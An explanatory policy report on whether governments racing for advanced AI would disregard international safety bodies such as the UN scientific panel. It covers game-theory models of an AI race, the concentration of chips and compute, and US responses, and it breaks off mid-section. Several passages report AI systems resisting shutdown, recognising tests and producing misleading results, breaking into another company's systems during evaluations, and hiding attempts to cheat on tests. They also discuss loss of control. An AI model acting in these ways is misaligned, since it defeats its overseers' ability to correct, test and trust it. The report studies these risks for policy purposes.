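# Would governments racing for advanced AI ignore international safety bodies, and what enforcement could change that?

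## Safety bodies, racing states and computing power

An international AI safety body is an organisation that assesses the risks of artificial intelligence and advises governments, but cannot compel them to act. The United Nations set up the first such scientific body with worldwide membership in 2025, after smaller groups of governments had started others. Companies in two rival countries, the United States and China, develop almost all of the leading general-purpose AI systems. A racing state is a government that speeds up AI development mainly because it fears that a rival will develop advanced AI first.

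In a hypothetical case, a company plans to train a frontier AI system, one that would be among the most capable general-purpose systems in existence. An international council of scientists reviews the plan and warns that the system is too dangerous because people may be unable to direct it, correct it or shut it down. The company's home government also has an intelligence estimate that the rival country is about six months behind. The government can stop the project, let it continue, delay it while engineers look for a fix, or try to get the rival to stop as well. The council cannot halt the project, find out whether the rival has a similar one under way, or give the government anything in exchange for a lost lead. What does the government do, and what would have to exist for it to choose restraint?

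### Advice, rules, verification and penalties

People who call for international oversight of AI may mean any of four things, and an organisation can provide one without the others.

An international body gives advice when it tells governments what the evidence shows or what they should do. The UN's scientific panel on AI did this in its first report, published in July 2026, and a government that ignores the report breaks no obligation.

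The European Union has written a binding rule that will require companies that put high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents. Under such a rule, a company that hides an incident breaks the law, even if no one finds out.

Verification means checking whether a party keeps its commitments without relying on its word. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verify civilian nuclear programmes by visiting plants and comparing the uranium and plutonium they find with the state's accounts. They can report a discrepancy but cannot punish the state for it.

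Others can penalize a party that breaks a rule, but penalties do not guarantee compliance. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, the UN Security Council barred other states from selling it heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. North Korea has tested five more nuclear devices since then.

In the case above, advice can change how dangerous the government believes its own project is, while verification and penalties affect what it expects its rival to do.

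### The bodies that exist

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not as government delegates. Their term runs from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington. The United States and China each have two members, the most the resolution allows for any nationality. The UN has no right to review or approve what the Panel writes.

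The Panel's mandate is scientific, not regulatory. The General Assembly asked for one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus shorter briefs as the Panel thinks necessary. The Panel may therefore set out evidence relevant to a decision but not tell governments what to decide. The General Assembly also confined it to the non-military domain, so a racing government's work on a powerful system for its armed forces is outside its remit. The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research, and nothing in the resolution entitles it to examine an unreleased model or a company's plans, so the council in the opening example is much stronger than the real Panel.

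In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal) will not violate their instructions. In laboratory settings, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and can produce misleading results, which weakens the evidence for any future warning. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

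The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which firm evidence of a risk may come too late to act on. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The Panel will therefore probably warn late, although governments will find it harder to dismiss its warnings as the view of one faction.

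The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can move faster when something has already gone wrong. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some concealed attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The Panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. Its accompanying announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term loss of control for cases where people have no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. The Panel did not predict a severe case, but it declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety.

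The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other interested groups. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. At each Dialogue, the Panel presents its annual report, and the two co-chairs of the meeting then write a summary of the discussion. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These consultations are the closest the arrangement comes to a negotiation, but their outcome will have no legal force and will only inform a later UN review. At that review, the General Assembly may also reconsider whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

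The International AI Safety Report, which is separate from the Panel and predates it, grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio also chairs the report, and its second edition came out in February 2026. Asked that month what had changed since the first edition, he pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work for long periods, hold credentials and use the internet with less human oversight, according to Digital Watch's session summary, *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). The UN Panel cites the report for several of its conclusions, including the evidence dilemma and the finding that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. When both bodies give governments the same warning, they may therefore be relying partly on the same review of the evidence.

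Several countries also have national institutes that test AI models. Ten members, including the European Union and the United States but not China, belong to a network they founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the new name as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. In 2026 the members completed their first joint guidance, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how independent testers should choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. This is useful because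 enforcing a limit on dangerous capabilities would require an agreed way to measure them. But the guidance sets no limit, and developers don't need the network's permission to train or release anything.

All four bodies supply advice or a place to discuss it, and governments have begun to ask for more. On the day the Panel published its September brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration initiated by Finland and Norway, which the President of the Republic of Finland made public in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to dpa-AFX, the declaration asks UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" once AI reaches certain levels of capability. Such an institution would add verification and perhaps rules, but the request does not mention penalties.

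### Chips, training runs and data centres

The most promising target for AI verification, penalties and controls is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their systems. Chips are easier to check and withhold than algorithms, which researchers can carry across borders in their heads. Chips are physical objects that very few firms can make, and the largest collections of them use as much electricity as a city.

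An AI chip is a processor that does vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, the arithmetic that today's AI models consist of. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The research group Epoch AI defines this unit in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* as the peak performance of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. The conversion is rough because a chip that is fast at one kind of work may be slower at another.

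A training run is the process that produces a model. Thousands of chips process enormous amounts of text, code and images, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly at each step to improve its predictions. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months. The result is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. A government warned before the run can prevent the model from being made by keeping the chips idle, but one warned afterwards has to control every copy.

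An AI data centre is one or more buildings, usually within about 10 kilometres of each other, that share an owner or operator and house AI chips and other specialised hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site at New Carlisle first as of November 2026. Amazon owns the site, the AI company Anthropic uses it, and its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at about 946 megawatts, then the Stargate site in Abilene, which OpenAI uses, at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre figures are estimates, many based on satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

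Ranking sites by computing capacity gives a different order, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would become the largest by this measure in July 2026, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The largest site had roughly 100,000 in September 2024, and the record has doubled about every seven months. Training runs are growing too, though developers do not necessarily devote a whole site to one run. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that, if trends held, the largest run in 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its projection for Colossus 2.

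### Who makes the chips and who owns them

A few companies dominate several steps of the AI chip supply chain. The UN Panel lists three steps at which a single company has 80% or more of the world market. ASML, in Europe, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in East Asia, manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most AI chips. The three largest suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, together have over 60% of that market. Any government with authority over one of these firms can decide who receives its products, which makes it possible to license chip exports.

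Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute it could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which implies a total of about 20 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a figure above 15 million in January, so the totals are still changing. The companies that own the chips are often not the ones using them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies. A government that wanted to stop a training run could therefore in many cases go to the cloud company as well as the developer.

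In 2025, the United States hosted 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and all other countries 10%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The count excludes any undiscovered clusters, but the gap between individual known sites is also large. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

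The Panel counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones, a ratio of less than two to one, while the ratio in compute is five to one. The number of notable models is a poor measure of which is best, but it suggests that a country can be far behind in chips and much closer in results. Compute ratios therefore don't measure how far behind a country is in time. An estimate that a rival is six months behind always depends on more than a count of chips, and it may be wrong.

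The Panel sent its report to all 193 UN member states. But the opening example involves a government that could stop a frontier project on its soil, and for now that government is almost certainly American or Chinese.

The report next goes through, premise by premise, the argument that a government racing for advanced AI would disregard a safety council. It then reviews how governments have treated AI bodies so far, and what rival powers did with advice and treaties in earlier arms races. A simple inequality then shows when a government would gain more from keeping an AI treaty than from breaking it. The report uses this inequality to test each enforcement tool: monitoring known chips and data centres, finding hidden projects, controlling chip exports, and penalising a great power that breaks the rules. The conclusion weighs how much these tools could change.

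## Why a racing state might disregard safety advice

A government can believe a safety council's warning and still have reasons to ignore it. In the case of the dangerous project and the rival six months behind, the prediction that the government will go ahead rests on four premises:

1. The country that leads in advanced AI gains a large advantage over its rivals, perhaps a decisive one.
2. A country that slows down alone loses that advantage.
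3. A safety council can neither stop the rival nor compensate the country that takes its advice.
4. When relative power conflicts with a shared risk, governments put relative power first.

If all four are true, a racing government will disregard any advice that would make it lose much of its lead. It may still take advice that would barely slow it down, such as a better way to test a model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that the essay captures the essence of the racing view and reportedly had influence in US policy circles. Goldstein and Salib, who oppose a race, describe in Lawfare the accompanying fear that coming second could mean annihilation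 in a war against an opponent whose AI-powered forces nobody can match.

A racing state might disregard safety advice because it fears that slowing down alone would help its rivals, and because international bodies have little power to constrain it. When the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed a ban on superintelligence in 2025, it wrote that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that most international institutions cannot constrain the states and companies that lead in AI, and that the UN generally cannot override sovereign governments on technology.

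Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in a 2025 strategy paper that officials in an AI race could accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind in relative power, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss the paper in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that disagrees with him.

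### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to check whether the conclusion follows. Two governments each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for the home government, and the same numbers apply to the rival with the roles reversed.

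| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Home government restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **Home government races** | 4 | 1 |

A government that races gets 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore better by one point whatever the rival does, so both governments race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table with the same ranking of outcomes to describe the view they reject. A council could correctly tell both governments that they would do better if both held back, but neither would change course because each already knows this.

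Suppose the council's evidence convinces the government that a hurried project carries a serious risk of losing control of the AI. Winning alone is then worth less, say 2 instead of 4.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Home government restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **Home government races** | 2 | 1 |

The better choice now depends on what the home government expects its rival to do. Let q be the probability it assigns to the rival restraining itself. Restraint is worth 3q on average, since it brings 3 if the rival also restrains itself and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q. Restraint is at least as good when 3q ≥ 1 + q, which means q must be at least one half. A government that puts q at 0.8 expects 2.4 from restraint and 1.8 from racing, so it restrains itself. At 0.3, it expects 0.9 from restraint and 1.3 from racing, so it races even though it accepts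 everything the council said about the danger.

This second game is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by being the only one to switch.

The payoffs in the right-hand column should be lower because a loss of control would harm everyone, but this does not affect the result. Taking 2 points off both entries turns them into −2 and −1, so racing is still one point better against a racing rival and the threshold stays at one half. A greater fear of defeat does raise the threshold. If losing to a racing rival counts as −3 instead of 0, and the other original numbers stay the same, the government needs to be 80% confident that the rival will restrain itself.

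The council's evidence can turn the first table into the second. But a report on the dangers of AI doesn't show whether a rival's training run is under way, so it gives the government little reason to raise q. To raise q, the government needs some way to observe the rival, or a reason to think the rival would lose by racing.

The post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for the race to change from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of a catastrophe and p the probability that the winner's system causes one, with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence valued at zero. A country that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD, so it prefers mutual restraint once p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is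 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race makes trust harder, as above, but it does not affect the threshold, so it cannot turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, also take account of how much speed a country gains by cutting corners. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Let A be the value of reaching it first, B the value of coming second, x the probability that a cautious country still beats a hurried one, and c the expected cost to both countries of a hurried project. Racing is always the better choice when

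(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so a shared cost above 2 makes mutual caution stable. Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI. A country may then keep an agreement because breaking it would start a race that hurts it later. But the game ends when AGI arrives, so the threat of later retaliation weakens as governments come to believe AGI is near. In every version of the model, a country that believes its rival is accelerating will accelerate too, which is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

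### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the racers' own assumptions make a race to superintelligence self-defeating. They criticise the idea of an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

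The first danger is war, because a rival that believed all this would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, hoping the fighting would stay limited. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which is unlikely to reassure China or Russia. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then there would be no one to race against. The United States might hide the project, but the enormous data centres it needed would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying makes things worse for the racer either way, because the lead disappears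 if spies can steal the model, and the rival has more reason to attack if they can't.

A racing state could also lose control of its AI, and a system that could defeat any army could destroy the state that built it. An advantage that large would probably require a very sudden jump in ability, because rivals would match or interrupt a gradual one, and a sudden jump leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is. They argue only that anyone who believes AI would give a decisive advantage must also consider loss of control more likely and more harmful.

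A project that avoided war and stayed under control would still give a few people overwhelming power over their own country. A company, a project leader or a part of the security services could stage a coup that no court or parliament could resist. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

If these dangers are real, winning alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative table gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (reading the column player's number first, as their argument requires). If the rival holds back with probability q, the expected value of restraint is 10q and that of racing is 1 + q, so restraint is better when q is above one in nine. This threshold is far below one half because mutual restraint is now eight points better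 than winning alone, instead of one.

A state determined to race could argue that the danger of war is overstated. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk nuclear war if it could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

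A bigger weakness is Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that an agreement would probably need very little enforcement. They argue that no rational government would want to build superintelligence if it trusted the others to abstain. That is true if both governments see the race as a trust dilemma. But if the rival's leaders think they can control the system, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the home government does. The home government can't be sure what they believe, so it can't rely on both sides being rational as much as Katzke and Futerman suggest.

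### When knowing more about a rival raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that information about rivals can increase the risk of disaster in a simple model of competing AI teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins the race. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

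A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is one third if each team knows only its own capability, and five twelfths, or about 42%, if each knows both teams' capabilities.

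When teams don't know their own capability, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises that chance by half a point, but it also adds a full point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so no team cuts safety. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones take risks with safety. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe, but in this example the lead is smaller than 1 three quarters of the time.

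An intelligence estimate that a rival is six months behind is this kind of information, and a council that published each country's progress could add to the danger. The model does not cover evidence that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit, because its teams have no agreement to keep, so the result does not count against verification. But inspectors would have to be careful about what else they revealed.

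In the model, risk also depends on factors other than information. Cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk under full information from 42% to about 23%, and having five teams instead of two raises it to about 67%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust and merging projects. When enmity is low and skill matters little, full public information can even be safer than each team knowing only about itself. These percentages describe an artificial race with a single prize and are not forecasts.

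### Is the advantage decisive?

All of these models include a prize for coming first, but people disagree about whether it would be global dominance or a head start of some months. Katzke and Futerman argue that a new system would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and could undermine nuclear deterrents. If progress is gradual, other countries can keep up with projects of their own, and a country that puts AI to good use throughout its economy may do well without being at the frontier.

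The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the condition about deterrents would hold. In Rendall and colleagues' summary of his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missiles, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other sceptics, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, think that spies would soon copy any breakthrough. Spies passed key information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union.

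Racing states can reasonably argue that copying might not erase a short lead. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation helps build the next, and the lead could grow faster than spies can close it. A stolen model also needs chips to run on, and the United States has far more of them than China. Rendall and colleagues argue that a weapon capable of defeating deterrence may be possible even if it is hard to conceive of today. They add that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. Governments' belief in a decisive advantage matters more for predicting their actions than whether that advantage would exist.

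Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries none but makes winning less likely. If the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, that threshold falls to about 0.8. Doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage therefore make restraint easier, even for a government that hasn't changed its mind about the danger.

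A government could also try to reduce the harm of coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled military power instead of concentrating on winning. If such preparations raised the payoff for showing restraint while a rival races from 0 to 0.5 in the trust dilemma above, the confidence in the rival's restraint that a government needs before restraining itself would drop from one half to one third.

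### Is the lead long enough to spend?

A country that is far enough ahead can slow down and still finish first. Aschenbrenner himself wanted the United States to build up a lead so that it could "cash in" part of it for safety work. *America First*, a recent essay, goes further by asking whether the United States could slow the pace of AI by itself, starting from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. If the claim is right, the United States would lose little from a pause shorter than its lead, and the premise that slowing alone forfeits the advantage would be false for now.

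It is hard for a government to know how long its lead is because chip counts and model counts give very different estimates, so a government that thinks it is six months ahead may be only two months ahead.

A lead also affects the two sides differently. Suppose the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model has a 90% chance of winning when both countries follow the same policy. By their formulas, the leader will pause once catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good, even if the follower keeps racing. The follower won't pause until catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, even if the leader has paused. Between those values the leader stops and the follower keeps going, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call subversion. A council that gives both countries the same advice may therefore persuade only the leader. As the follower catches up, the two approach parity, where the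 pressure to race is greatest. The model has only one round, so it does not show what a leader would do as its lead shrank.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this pattern. In a laboratory race, people chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their position in the race mattered more than their appetite for risk. This is weak evidence about how the US or Chinese government would act, because the findings came from exploratory analysis and the participants, unlike governments, did not have advisers and months to think.

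Rendall and colleagues doubt that a leading state would use its lead to work on safety, because the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. Racers also argue that a pause would hold up the safety work it was meant to allow, because researchers need advanced models to study and may need them as assistants. This argument has some merit, but researchers would still have the strongest existing models during a pause at the frontier.

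A country can adopt some safety measures without losing its lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over the past four years without dramatically slowing innovation. These rules require companies to register and test their models. This is good evidence that a racing state can impose such requirements without falling behind, but much weaker evidence that it could also follow advice to abandon a frontier training run.

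### Who decides for a state?

The tables treat each country as one player with one set of preferences, which Roussel and colleagues admit is a simplification. A US administration also faces elections every four years, and what helps it win them may harm the country later. Outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most important decisions about AI development, according to Chatham House, and they have commercial reasons to resist disclosure and limits on what they build.

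These companies also influence what their government believes about the rival. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated people and organisations have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on such a race, and they see neither side imposing the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States, for example, has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

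The American Enterprise Institute gives a counterexample: in 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. But a company's plan is not a government decision, in China or in America.

A US government that wrongly believes China is racing has set q too low. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so an American crash programme meant to answer a supposed Chinese one could lead China to start one.

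Divisions inside a country can make racing more likely, because a company or a politician may collect most of the gains from speed while everyone shares the risk. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that a leader who hopes superintelligence will defeat ageing has a personal reason to hurry. But these divisions also give an international safety body more people to persuade. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. A legislature that agreed with the majority could limit AI companies even if the president preferred to race.

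### Doubting the danger and accepting it

One reason a leader may ignore a warning from an international safety body is that they think it is exaggerating the danger. Such a leader sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which winning alone has the highest payoff. Better evidence of the danger could change their mind. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a US government that "wakes up" to the danger might consider a treaty with China or strict rules for its own companies, which it would have dismissed before.

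A government concerned only with survival could accept a safety warning and race anyway. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the government believes that its own project has a 10% chance of ending in a fatal loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as a fatal loss of control in its own project, whether or not China controls the system. It builds because that looks like the smaller threat to the country's existence, not because it puts power above survival, as the premise about relative power implies.

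A change in either estimate could alter the government's decision. If a council persuaded it that its own project carried a 25% risk, holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be safer if inspectors gave the government grounds to lower its estimate of the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%. The UN Panel has no inspectors, and without access to unreleased models it will rarely be able to raise the risk estimate for a particular project that much.

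Warnings can also encourage a state to race. If a council reports that a system may be strong enough to escape its developers' control, a government may conclude that it is also strong enough to defeat the country's enemies. The report then raises both the shared cost c and the prize A − B in the RAND inequality. If the prize rises faster than the cost, a more alarming report makes racing more attractive. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this possible link between costs and rewards.

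The best argument for safety advice is that an international body can show rival governments that they both fear a loss of control, which a national body cannot do. Mutual restraint requires each government to know that the other shares its fear. Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives of the United States and China to favour cooperation only if the two share an assessment that the risks exceed the benefits of coming first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that including risks that build up over time in a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

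A panel with American and Chinese members that publishes one set of findings is a reasonable way to assess the risks of advanced AI. The findings could make a rival somewhat more likely to hold back by giving it reason to fear the technology. But each government would know only what the other had read, and would still need evidence that the other's chips were idle.

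## How governments have treated AI safety bodies so far

When people say that a government ignores a safety body, they may mean that its officials neither read nor answer the body's reports. They may also mean that the government opposes the body, for instance by voting against it or trying to keep its mandate small, or that it endorses the body but accepts no obligation and changes nothing. A government acts on a body's findings only when they lead it to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a model.

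If the argument about racing states is right, a racing government will not act on a safety body's findings when doing so would greatly reduce its lead. It could still be silent, hostile or friendly towards the body, because none of these slows its AI projects. How a government votes on a safety body is therefore weak evidence of whether it is racing or showing restraint.

No government has yet faced the choice in the opening example. The UN Panel published its first report only in July 2026, and its mandate does not allow it to tell governments what to do. The best available evidence is how governments have treated safety bodies, what they have said about slowing down, and what they did on their own when they thought a model was dangerous.

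### The United States

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Newsday reported. Russia and China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. The other 72 of the 193 member states recorded no position. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Panel's Russian member, so a country's recorded position could have little to do with AI.

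Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said its members had been chosen in a "non-transparent way". UN Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Lovelace also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She told the UN to stay away from technologies that will determine "economic and strategic competition", according to Desmarais in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*.

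Washington's complaint about competition is consistent with a race for advanced AI, and so, less directly, is its worry about authoritarian influence. But it could have made its other complaints about a UN panel on any technology, even one in which it had no rival.

The Panel can't slow down a racing state, but Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, gave a reason for opposing it when he spoke at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He said international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported. A government that expects an advisory body to become a regulator has a reason to oppose it early, whether the government is racing or only protective of its sovereignty.

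Kratsios had already told an audience in India in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and that the administration had said so many times, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains, that other governments should instead pursue "innovation sovereignty" by making it easier for companies to build and invest. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction".

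The administration rejected calls to slow AI development just as firmly. On 8 September a former Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and within days the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he mocked claims that AI could "kill us all" at the UN General Assembly on 22 September and promised not to stifle AI's growth. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that there was no reason to pause and that each country should regulate AI for its own people, according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*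 (2026).

Later that week, Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. As it ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and gave that lead as a reason not to open American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

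Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead like this and give up part of it for safety, but Trump wants to keep all of it. If Trump believes his own estimate, he can't be refusing a three-month pause because China would overtake the United States in that time. He may think the estimate is too uncertain to rely on, or he may want the lead for its own sake. What he said doesn't fit the simple account of a government that would like to slow down but is afraid to.

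### An American model goes dark

In June, the same administration had already ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were among the most capable in the world. The company took both offline to comply. Anthropic said the potential security issue did not warrant this, KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

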